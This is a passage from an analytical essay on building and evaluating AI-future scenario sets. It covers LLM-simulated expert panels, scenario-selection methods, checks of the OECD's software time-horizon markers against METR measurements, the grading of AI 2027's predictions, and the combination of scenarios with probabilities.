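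A cross-impact balance needs many scores, and experts are expensive. Ross and Ross had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three outcomes each, which makes about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores, far more than most workshops could discuss. The researchers told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. They then ran 10,000 simulations up to 2050, varying the scores at random, with larger variations where the panel had expressed less confidence.

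A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders such as industry, unions and environmental groups, considered four shortlisted pathways and chose one that reaches net zero emissions. This choice is weak evidence about Germany's prospects, because the researchers had framed the task to favour pathways that reach net zero by 2050. They had also screened out pathways with backsliding, late rushes or large jumps that lacked a credible explanation. The screening makes the final story easier to believe, but may remove some of the surprises the random variations were meant to produce.

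The work demonstrates only that the process can run from start to finish, and it has not been peer reviewed. The researchers did not compare the scores with those of human experts, so nobody knows whether a human panel would have produced similar scenarios. One model played all five characters, so their opinions are not independent, and their arguments may reflect the instruction to disagree more than real differences in knowledge. The researchers suggest that different models could play the experts, which might help a little.

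The method does have two practical advantages. Anyone can search the full discussions, which run to more than 250,000 words, to find out why the panel gave a particular score. This is rarely possible after a workshop. A team can also easily repeat the exercise with a different panel. If a scenario disappears when an economist replaces an engineer, the team learns that the scenario depends on one kind of expertise and can ask real experts about that point.

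### Choosing for difference

In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) treat the choice as an optimisation problem. A computer searches a large collection of scenarios for a small group that meets stated criteria, including diversity. A simple way to apply the diversity criterion is to measure the distance between each pair of scenarios and pick the group whose closest pair is farthest apart.

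The distance between two of the British scenarios is the sum of the differences between their scores on all six axes. Slow Burn and Take-Off are the furthest apart, at 17 points out of a possible 24, and Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest, at 8. A computer that could use any combination of scores could find five scenarios that are all at least 12 points apart, using only 1s and 5s. But every score in that set would be an extreme, and some of the scenarios might be impossible, so a team has to check plausibility first.

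The distance also depends on how the team weighs the axes. Suppose it considers a version of Slow Burn with capability raised from 1 to 5, so that progress is very fast but adoption and job losses stay low. The British set lacks this kind of future, but a program that selects for distance would probably reject it as a near-copy because it lies only 4 points from Slow Burn. The labour ministry might agree, since few people lose their jobs in either future, but a department that protects power stations from cyberattacks would consider the two futures quite different.

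Scenarios can also be considered different if every pair of outcomes from two uncertainties appears together at least once. With six two-ended uncertainties, this takes at least six scenarios. In one scenario, every uncertainty is low. Across the other five, each uncertainty is high in a different group of three. Any two of these groups overlap, so every pair of uncertainties is high together in at least one scenario, and each is also high in a scenario where the other is low. If all the pairs were plausible, the British office could therefore have covered fast progress with slow uptake, and every other pairing of extremes, by using six scenarios instead of five.

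Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, a program that selects scenarios with different outcomes. It uses a logic solver instead of a language model, partly because stories written by language models often contradict themselves. An analyst first describes the actors, what they want, and which events can follow from which conditions. The program then finds every distinct outcome the actors can reach within a fixed number of events and produces one story for each.

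The researchers tested it on six countries, starting from their relations on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program found eight of these combinations. Five pairs of countries went to war in at least one of the eight, and three of those pairs had actually exchanged attacks by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs fought.

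Five pairs drawn at random would include all three of those wars about 2% of the time. But the researchers published the test after the wars, and they chose the countries and wrote the rules, so the result is much weaker evidence than a set published in 2021 would have been. Some of the stories were wrong even when the outcome was right. In the program's version, for example, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia before Russia attacks.

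The limit of five events also affects the set of outcomes. The program found five outcomes when the limit was four events and 11 when it was seven. The five-event set had no scenario in which Russia was fighting Ukraine while Iran was fighting the United States, although both conflicts were under way in June 2025. In a second test, on shipping, the program could not predict that a shipping line would move cargo across Panama by rail, because the model did not include a railway.

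### Scenario discovery

Unlike these methods, *scenario discovery* starts from the decision that somebody has to make. The analyst takes a plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The method often serves as a step in robust decision making. Bryant and Lempert (2010) set it out in *Thinking inside the box* and applied it to a proposed US requirement for renewable energy.

The analyst runs a computer model many times with different inputs and marks the runs in which the plan fails. A search program then looks for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. One common program starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one input, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. The ranges left at the end define the scenario.

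Two numbers describe how good a box is. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside it. *Density* is the share of runs inside it that are failures. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the planner intends to keep funding her present programming courses until 2030, and counts the plan as a failure if more than a third of the graduates can't find work. She runs a model of the labour market 1,000 times and finds 200 failures.

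| Conditions | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles in under five months | 320 | 160 | 80% | 50% |
| The same, and firms adopt AI within two years | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| The same, and courses last more than a year | 50 | 48 | 24% | 96% |

Each added condition makes failure more likely inside the box but leaves more failures outside it. The last box predicts failure very reliably but contains less than a quarter of the failures. She might choose the middle box, which has two conditions and contains most of the failures, and then run the search again on the 80 it misses. The program can show her the trade-off, but she has to decide how much coverage to give up for a simpler or more reliable description.

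Analysts usually spread their runs across the possible inputs without claiming that all the inputs are equally likely, so 200 failures in 1,000 runs don't mean a 20% chance of failure. Likewise, a density of 80% doesn't mean that the plan has an 80% chance of failing if the two conditions hold. If the planner had done more runs with fast doubling times, she would have found more failures without learning anything about the future.

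The scenarios are also specific to the plan. If the ministry replaced its long courses with short ones in checking AI systems' work, the new plan might fail under different conditions, such as slow uptake of AI, when firms still want people who can write code. Changing the definition of failure would also change the boxes. The search can only find dangers the model includes, which is a serious limitation while researchers have no agreed model of AI's effect on jobs.

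Carlsen and colleagues combined this approach with the search for difference, looking for small sets of scenarios that expose weaknesses in a plan and also differ from one another. Their case was water infrastructure in African river basins. Combining the two criteria helps to avoid a set of four scenarios that all describe the same failure.

### What each method selects for

Fast progress with slow uptake would have a different fate under each method.

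| Method | What the team selects for | Fast progress with slow uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Two axes | Contrast on two questions | Included if these are the two axes |
| Morphological analysis | Outcomes that can occur together | Survives unless experts reject the pair, but the team may drop it later |
| Cross-impact balance | Outcomes that support one another | Included, with strong rivalry between governments, on the scores above |
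| Greatest distance | Difference on every axis | Probably excluded as too close to Slow Burn |
| An addition for balance | A mix of good and bad news | Probably excluded, since Augmented Growth already has good news about jobs |
| Scenario discovery | Danger to one plan | Included if the plan closes beginners' courses early |

An outcome's absence from a set is very weak evidence that it is unlikely, and its presence is very weak evidence that it is likely. Readers make mistakes when they use a set for a purpose it wasn't built for, and the most common is probably to treat a set built to stretch people's thinking as the range of what could happen. All eight of Polyscene's outcomes for the six countries include at least one war, because the researchers excluded peace before the search began. They required every scenario to depart from the conventional expectation, which was that no pair would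 be at war. Someone who took the eight as a range would conclude that war was certain.

The first British set may have had an effect of this kind. The Government Office for Science commissioned research on what members of the public thought of its five scenarios, none of which was largely benign. Participants put safety first and found the risks of AI easier to imagine than the opportunities. They may well have held these views already, but the office had chosen the scenarios partly for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence of how people would weigh risks and opportunities after reading a balanced set.

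The opposite mistake is to use a set chosen for plausibility to test whether a plan would survive a disaster. A team that removes the least plausible combinations may also remove the rare event that would ruin the plan. To address this, the Government Office for Science recommends a separate exercise in which officials add unexpected shocks to its scenarios, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had relied on. A department that uses the five scenarios without the shocks tests its plan only against futures that the office's experts found plausible.

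## How can a scenario set be tested when its members share assumptions?

Nobody can score a lone marker, because it has no stated probability. In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, the 50% time horizon for software reaches 24 days in mid-2030. If the real figure turns out to be three hours or thirty years, Hobbs and colleagues can truthfully say that 24 days was only an illustration. Either result would count against a forecaster who had given an 80% interval of 10 to 60 days.

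Several markers give readers more to check, including whether the outcome fell inside the set, which path it followed, how soon it overtook a marker, and whether the causes described in the story occurred.

An outcome that falls inside a scenario set is weaker evidence for the set than it seems. Suppose someone drew $n$ markers at random from the same distribution as the outcome. They leave $n+1$ gaps, counting the two open ends, and the outcome is equally likely to land in any of them. It therefore falls outside the set with probability $2/(n+1)$, which is 40% for four markers. Scenario writers widen their sets on purpose, so outcomes should fall outside less often, but one that does is still only weak evidence against the set. An outcome inside the set can be even weaker evidence in its favor. The OECD's top software marker for 2030 is "over 1 month", with no upper limit, and AI systems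 have already passed the lowest marker, so any outcome will fall inside the set unless AI gets worse.

### The OECD's software markers after one year

The lowest marker is 274 minutes, in the Progress Stalls scenario. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR added it to its chart on 19 December with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original task suite. So a system had passed one of the OECD's markers for 2030 about two months before the paper came out.

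It passed by a small margin, though. METR's January 2026 comparison gives the 289-minute estimate a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. If we treat the lower part of that interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 46% chance that the true horizon was still below the marker's 274 minutes. On the newer Time Horizon 1.1 suite, the estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, and the chance drops to about 32%. Claude Opus 4.6 removed most of the doubt in February 2026, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the marker's 4.6 hours.

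February 2026 was about four months after the starting date implied by the OECD's figures. The first doubling takes seven months in all three of the paths that keep growing, and Progress Stalls presumably follows the same line until it levels off at 274 minutes. All four paths were therefore at the same point:

$$137\times 2^{4/7}\approx 204\text{ minutes, or }3.4\text{ hours}$$

If the slowdown and the speed-up had started immediately instead of after the first doubling, the three growing paths would have ranged from 186 to 213 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, about three and a half times the value those paths shared. METR's entire interval also lies above all four paths.

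But this comparison mixes two task suites. The OECD's 137 minutes for GPT-5 comes from METR's original suite of 170 tasks, and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 comes from the new suite of 228. METR had also rewritten or re-timed 53 of the old tasks. GPT-5 scores 214 minutes on the new suite. The OECD's starting date is also awkward, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost three months before the paths begin. Each new row of the table adds one correction and keeps the earlier ones.

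| Assumption changed | Steady path in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| None (as published) | 3.4 hours |
| Base of 214 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Start in August 2025 | 6.5 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (METR's rate since 2023) | 9.4 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (METR's rate since 2024) | 14.8 hours |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The new base and the earlier start close about half of the gap, measured in doublings, and bring the steady path inside METR's interval. A faster rate would close the rest, but so would some bad luck in the measurement. The published paths were clearly too low, while the evidence that the seven-month doubling time was wrong is weaker. (The 214 minutes predate a correction that METR made in March, so the true base for this comparison may be slightly lower.)

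METR's own checks support the same conclusion. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that counting only tasks it had never made public lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for noise in the human times might lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The published paths would fit only if all three reductions applied in full, as if they were unrelated, which would bring the 12 hours down to 3.3. But 7 hours and 11 minutes is only about 40 minutes above the steady path once that path's base and starting date are corrected.

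The stall marker also depends on the base. Doubling 214 minutes gives 428 minutes, which Opus 4.5 had not reached. Opus 4.6 had, although it exceeded that mark by only three minutes on the private tasks alone.

The stray figure of 217 minutes in the OECD's annex may be a typing error. METR gives GPT-5's original horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes (137 minutes), which somebody could easily have copied as 217. The 217 figure happens to be within three minutes of METR's later estimate.

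The scenario set also does poorly when tested against 80% horizons. The OECD's chart starts at 26 minutes, so its steady path reaches about 48 minutes in early May 2026, when METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This test isn't fully separate from the one using 50% horizons. METR (2026) explained in a January note on the limits of time horizons that both horizons come from one curve with two parameters. Doing better on hard tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon.

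The paths have fallen further behind later measurements. METR changed its suite again in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. When OpenAI released Astra in September, the four paths stood at 4.6, 5.7, 6.1 and 6.4 hours. Progress Accelerates, the fastest, doesn't reach 40 hours until November 2027. The figure for Astra is second-hand and comes from a third set of tasks, but the fastest path has kept up only if that figure is too high by a factor of six.

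### Which path, and which causes?

The measured horizons can't yet show that the world is following Progress Accelerates, because the paths have barely separated. Progress Slows and Progress Continues don't differ by a factor of two until about March 2028, and Progress Accelerates doesn't lead Progress Continues by that much until the following month. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so for more than two years after publication, a single measurement would hardly be enough to distinguish the paths, even if one of them were exactly right.

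Readers can check the causes sooner. Progress Stalls requires existing methods to reach hard limits soon after 2025, and nothing in METR's results suggests that they did. One cause in Progress Accelerates is AI that speeds up AI research, which METR investigated at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the increase to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason.

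The OECD's rule for Progress Accelerates produces a much slower acceleration. Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, so the rate of progress doesn't reach 1.9 times its starting value until about August 2028. If METR is right, and if benchmark scores and time horizons speed up together, the cause described in the scenario arrived almost two years before the rule produces that rate.

Outsiders can't properly check the finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The result also depends on which systems count. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. The OECD takes its starting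 values from public models and doesn't specify in its scenarios whether a company's unreleased systems would count.

The measure itself may also be misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than on benchmarks. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. If he is right, software horizons could pass every marker in the OECD set while offices changed about as little as in the Progress Slows scenario. Results on METR's newest tasks give this some support. Newsroom America reports that AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept improving on work that a computer can check.

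### How many scenarios are there really?

Hobbs and colleagues based their four scenarios for the future on the same assumptions about the past. Each software path starts from 137 minutes, so if the true base was 56% higher, all four markers should be too. The first doubling time affects only three of them, because Progress Stalls ends after one doubling however long that takes. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to six multiplies the 2030 marker by 1.3 in Progress Slows, by 2.5 in Progress Continues, and by more than a thousand in Progress Accelerates.

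Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent estimates that a group of related estimates is worth. Suppose there are $n$ estimates, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

Independent estimates would give $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

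independent estimates. With $r=0$, four estimates count as four. With $r=0.5$ they count as 1.6, and with $r=0.8$ as 1.2. Adding more hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$. At $r=0.8$, a thousand estimates would still be worth only 1.25.

The formula is for several estimates of the same quantity, whereas scenarios describe different futures on purpose. For a scenario set, it can measure how many separate chances the set offers of avoiding or noticing an error in the starting assumptions. The figure of 1.2 for the OECD set is therefore not a count of how many different scenarios it contains.

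A correlation of 0.8 is reasonable for the first year or so. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, roughly a factor of two each way, which gives the base a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a doubling time between four and seven months, the rate adds another half a doubling of uncertainty after 12 months. Suppose the assumptions peculiar to each story add 0.35 of a doubling. That last number is invented. The correlation is then the shared variance divided by the total:

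$$r=\frac{0.5^2+0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.5^2+0.35^2}\approx 0.8$$

In February 2026 the real correlation was even higher, because the four paths had not yet diverged. By 2030 it should be much lower, because whether progress slows down or speeds up will matter far more than whether GPT-5 started at 137 or 214 minutes.

### What happened to the climate and energy scenarios

Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*, a commentary in *Nature*, examined a shared assumption in the IPCC's emissions scenarios from 2000. None of the scenarios included new climate policies, so readers could take them as showing how much policy had to do. But the scenarios already assumed that economies would use energy more efficiently and switch to cleaner sources by themselves. Pielke and colleagues compared the scenarios with a world whose technology stood still, and calculated that two-thirds or more of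 the improvement needed to stabilise greenhouse gases was already built in.

Suppose exactly two-thirds of the improvement is built into the scenarios, leaving one-third for policy. If only half of that two-thirds happens, policy must also supply the missing third, which doubles its task. A government that tested its plans against every IPCC scenario would have missed this risk, because every scenario included the automatic improvement. Pielke and colleagues thought the danger was real, since Asia's coal-fired growth had recently made the world economy more carbon-intensive.

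Van Vuuren and Riahi (2008) replied in *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?* that a few years of fast growth are weak evidence about emissions over a century. They added that economies had long been getting more out of each unit of energy without any climate policy, so it would have been strange to assume that this would stop. Their reply defends the assumption of continued gains as a best guess, but Pielke and colleagues' complaint still holds, because a set meant to cover deep uncertainty should include at least one scenario in which the best guess is wrong.

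Actual emissions have supported each side at different times. In 2010 the world emitted about 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels and industry, more than in five of the IPCC's six illustrative scenarios, which made the set look too low. Growth then slowed, and emissions in 2019 were about 10 billion tonnes, in the lower half of the scenarios' range of 9.0 to 12.1 billion for 2020.

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen et al., 2021) made the comparison more thoroughly, using four generations of scenarios and emissions from 1990 to 2018. Global emissions had stayed close to the medium scenarios in each generation, but poorer countries had followed the scenarios of rapid growth or regional rivalry, while rich countries had been closer to those of sustainability. These differences partly cancelled in the global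 total. A scenario can therefore match the outcome for the wrong reasons, and a planner in India or Germany who had relied on the medium scenario would have been misled about her own country.

Researchers have compared scenario ranges directly with probability ranges for US energy. The US Energy Information Administration publishes a yearly outlook with a main projection and several side cases, such as high and low oil prices. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) fitted a bell curve to the errors of past outlooks, placed it around each new projection, and tested it on years they had not used for the fitting. These simple ranges estimated uncertainty more accurately than the agency's scenarios did. The researchers then published such ranges for 18 quantities in the 2016 outlook.

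The energy agency runs its side cases through the same model as its main projection, changing a few inputs each time, so errors elsewhere in the model appear in all of them. Its past errors include every kind of mistake it has made, even those nobody wrote a scenario about, but they can't include a kind it has never made. AI scenario writers also have a practical problem, because they have only one or two years of past scenarios, while the agency has decades of old outlooks.

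### Scoring a set by adding weights

Kaack and colleagues scored the ranges with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which anyone can apply to a scenario set after giving each marker a weight. For every possible threshold, the score compares the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below it with what happened, which counts as 1 or 0. It squares the difference and adds up the results over all thresholds:

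$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(y)-\mathbf{1}[y\ge x]\big)^2\,dy$$

Here $x$ is the outcome and $F(y)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $y$. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is simply the distance between the forecast and the outcome. For markers at positions $y_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the formula becomes

$$\text{CRPS}=\sum_i w_i\,|y_i-x|-\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,|y_i-y_j|$$

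The first term is the average distance from the markers to the outcome. The second term rewards spread, so that an honest wide forecast isn't penalized as if it were confident.

Time horizons vary so widely that it makes sense to measure distance in doublings. Equal doublings are not always equal steps in difficulty, but Fithian found the main exception between two and 30 minutes, well below the OECD's markers. The four software markers for mid-2030 are 1, 4.7, 8 and 15.3 doublings above the base of 137 minutes. The last figure is calculated without the OECD's one-month limit, because "over 1 month" is not a number that can be scored.

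The table scores two invented weightings of the markers against two imaginary outcomes. One weighting gives each marker 25%. The other gives 10% to Progress Stalls, 40% to Progress Slows, 40% to Progress Continues and 10% to Progress Accelerates. The table also scores the planner's forecaster, whose median was 4,000 hours. His range was for the end of 2030, but it is used here as a mid-2030 forecast.

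| Forecast | Outcome of 6 doublings (146 hours) | Outcome of 12 doublings (about 9,400 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Most weight in the middle | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Planner's forecaster | 3.1 | 1.0 |

With equal weights and the lower outcome, the average distance is 4.4 doublings. Subtracting the credit for spread, 2.9, leaves 1.5. The middle weighting does better if progress is moderate and worse if it is fast. The forecaster does badly in the first case because he expected far longer horizons.

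The ranking depends heavily on the weights, and the OECD supplied none, so a bad score may result from weights that someone else chose. If the OECD published even rough weights, readers could score the set fairly against a forecaster. They would still need many outcomes, because luck largely determines whether each of these forecasts wins or loses on a single result.

Changing the weights also can't correct an error that all the scenarios share. In February 2026 all four paths were at 204 minutes, while METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes. Because the four values are the same, the score's second term is zero and the score is 1.8 doublings whatever the weights.

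### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions that readers can check. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that this level of detail makes predictions less likely to be true, but he thought specific hypotheses were worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a *pace*, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. Counting from the story's publication in April, the increase took six months instead of two, a pace of about a third. Revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

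The authors put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. The grouped figures ran from 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The reason for grouping was sensible, but the choice greatly affects the projected dates. The story's takeoff, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence, begins 21 months after publication. At a pace of 84% it would begin in May 2027, and at 58% in April 2028.

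At 65% of the story's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A further adjustment for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The main assumption behind a pace figure is that the world will go through the same events as the story in the same order, only faster or slower. A pace of 65% is not a 65% chance that the story is true. If AI never automated AI research, the figure could stay near 65% for two years and then become meaningless.

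The choice of baseline can affect how progress compares with a forecast as much as the progress itself does. METR's 80% horizon for coding was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' 2025 timeline model. The same measurements showed it rising at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on their original graph, which contained an error.

Measuring pace can also make a revised estimate look like a lack of progress. The authors scored AI's speed-up of software research as far behind schedule, mainly because they now thought it had been smaller in early 2025 than they had believed when writing the story. By the end of 2025, it had reached roughly the level they had first assumed for early 2025. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that this explained most of a later, very low score of 17%. The speed-up may have grown at close to the predicted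 rate from a lower starting point, but the percentage would not show this.

The authors judged that their qualitative predictions mostly did well. AI agents appeared and struggled to attract ordinary users. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that a passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it. They overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which they had imagined as three to nine months and later put at up to two months.

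By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The estimate may have risen partly because the group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a bad miss. In the story, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual system scored 74.5%.

METR's report on Anthropic then prompted another reassessment. *AI 2027* had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR measured progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate by October. METR's figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers overall progress on benchmarks and includes causes other than AI. Still, Zvi read the report as putting reality several months ahead of the scenario, and Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Within a year, informed readers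 had judged progress to be at two-thirds of the scenario's pace and also ahead of its schedule, mostly because they looked at different indicators.

### Testing the shared assumptions directly

Scenario writers don't have to wait for events to expose a shared assumption. They can test their set before publishing it.

1. List every starting value, rate, measure and cause that all the scenarios have in common.
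2. Change each one in turn to another value that a reasonable person might defend, and recalculate every marker.
3. Report which markers merge, change places or stop making sense, and which decisions would change as a result.

The table does this for the OECD's software markers for mid-2030.

| Shared assumption | Change | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 137 to 214 minutes | Progress Continues passes the one-month limit and has the same marker as Progress Accelerates |
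| Starting date | Late October to early August 2025 | The same two markers merge, with Progress Continues at 32 days |
| First doubling time | 7 to 4 months | Progress Accelerates becomes infinite in early 2029 and has no value for 2030 |
| Success rate | 50% to 80% | Progress Continues falls from 24 days to 4.6 |
| Type of task | METR's tasks to companies' real work | Nobody can recalculate the markers without better data |

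Changing the doubling time causes the worst failure. If it is four months instead of seven, the rule for Progress Accelerates produces no number for the year the scenario describes. Hobbs and colleagues published results for other values of the 10% speed-up, but not for other values of the seven-month doubling time, which matters just as much.

Some of these failures won't affect a particular reader. The planner at the labour ministry loses money if the horizon passes sixteen working years by the end of 2030. On the steady path from 137 minutes, that happens if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months or faster. Starting from 214 minutes changes the limit only to 4.7 months, so she can ignore the argument about GPT-5's exact horizon, even though it explains a good part of the set's early failure. The doubling time matters much more to her. At the OECD's seven months, the steady path would stay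 well short of her threshold, while at the 3.6 months that Faisal reports, it would pass the threshold by the end of 2029.

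## Can scenarios and probabilities be combined?

A team can combine scenarios and probabilities by dividing the future into a few classes, giving each class a probability, and writing a story for each one. Readers learn about causes from the stories and about likelihood from the probabilities. Several groups have tried this with AI, and most of the difficulties have come from the boundaries between the classes.

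### The appliedAI Institute's three projections

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, published *Preparing for the Age of AI* in March 2026. The study covers 36 months and gives a probability for each of three projections. The probabilities on the institute's website were unchanged when it last reviewed them on 6 August.

- **Plateau (5%):** AI systems improve only marginally, and most change comes from people adopting what already exists.
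- **Continued Pace (50%):** Progress goes on at roughly the rate of recent years. AI agents carry out work with several steps under moderate supervision.
- **Accelerated Pace (45%):** Advances build on one another, AI contributes to AI research, and systems run large projects with little human help.

The projections differ only in how fast AI improves. The institute treats adoption, regulation and job losses as consequences and describes them separately under each projection.

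The appliedAI Institute based its probabilities on four drivers: new designs for AI models, the autonomy of agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It combined the evidence using what it calls "structured judgment" rather than a formula. It gives Plateau only 5%, mainly because all four drivers would have to stall at once. Four independent drivers, each with an even chance of stalling, would all stall about 6% of the time. But the institute also says the drivers speed one another up, and linked drivers are more likely to stall together than independent ones. It bases the 45% partly on forecasts by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies benefit when investors expect fast progress.

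The institute uses the probabilities to sort 33 measures for European governments and companies. It considers 20 worthwhile in any projection. Another eight matter if progress continues or accelerates, so it labels them 95%. The remaining five matter only if progress accelerates, so it labels them 45%. A retraining platform is among the 20, and a contingency plan for sudden mass job losses is among the five.

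This is close to what the planner at the labour ministry needs, but she would still have to compare each measure's label with its break-even probability. A cheap contingency plan labelled 45% could easily be a better use of her money than a measure that does a little good in every projection.

### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute has used three scenarios for 2030 in two surveys, but asked different questions about them in each. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the scenarios as follows.

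- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory.

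A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but it counts even if hardly anyone uses it.

In the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which leaves 49% for moderate.

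These shares are not probabilities, although the institute at first presented them that way. Suppose every expert is certain that 2030 will be a mixed case in which 23% of the panel choose rapid and most choose moderate. The average answer for rapid would be 23%, even though no expert thought rapid could be the most popular choice. It would be more useful to a planner to ask how likely more than half the panel are to choose rapid.

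Karger and colleagues directly asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for probabilities in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The groups gave similar average probabilities for slow progress, according to figures in Wladawsky-Berger (2026): 39% for economists, 38% for AI experts, 45% for superforecasters and 41% for the public.

They also forecast how the US economy would perform if each scenario came true. The table takes economists' average probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, their median growth forecasts from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and their median forecasts of labour force participation from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Participation is the share of adults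 who have a job or are looking for one.

| Scenario for 2030 | Probability | GDP growth by 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% | 55.0% |

These numbers let us check whether the economists' forecasts are consistent with each other, which an ordinary scenario set doesn't. Weighting the three forecasts by their probabilities gives growth of 2.6% and participation of 57.6%. When the economists forecast the same quantities without a scenario, their medians were 2.5% and about 58%. These answers fit together well, since medians don't have to average exactly. A large gap would have suggested that the economists had forgotten their own probabilities or had left some futures out.

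The survey also asked about the effects of policies within a scenario, the kind of conditional question Sarma and colleagues wanted forecasters to answer. In the rapid scenario, economists expected participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. They thought a retraining programme would raise it by one percentage point, or 2.76 million people, which is less than a third of the fall. The planner therefore has reason to revisit her assumption that her full retraining reserve would prevent all the losses.

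A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP's experts expect losses from cybercrime by 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. But a world with rapid progress might also have more online business to steal from, or governments that regulate less. These differences could account for part of the gap, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily reduce losses by that much.

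### Drawing the boundaries

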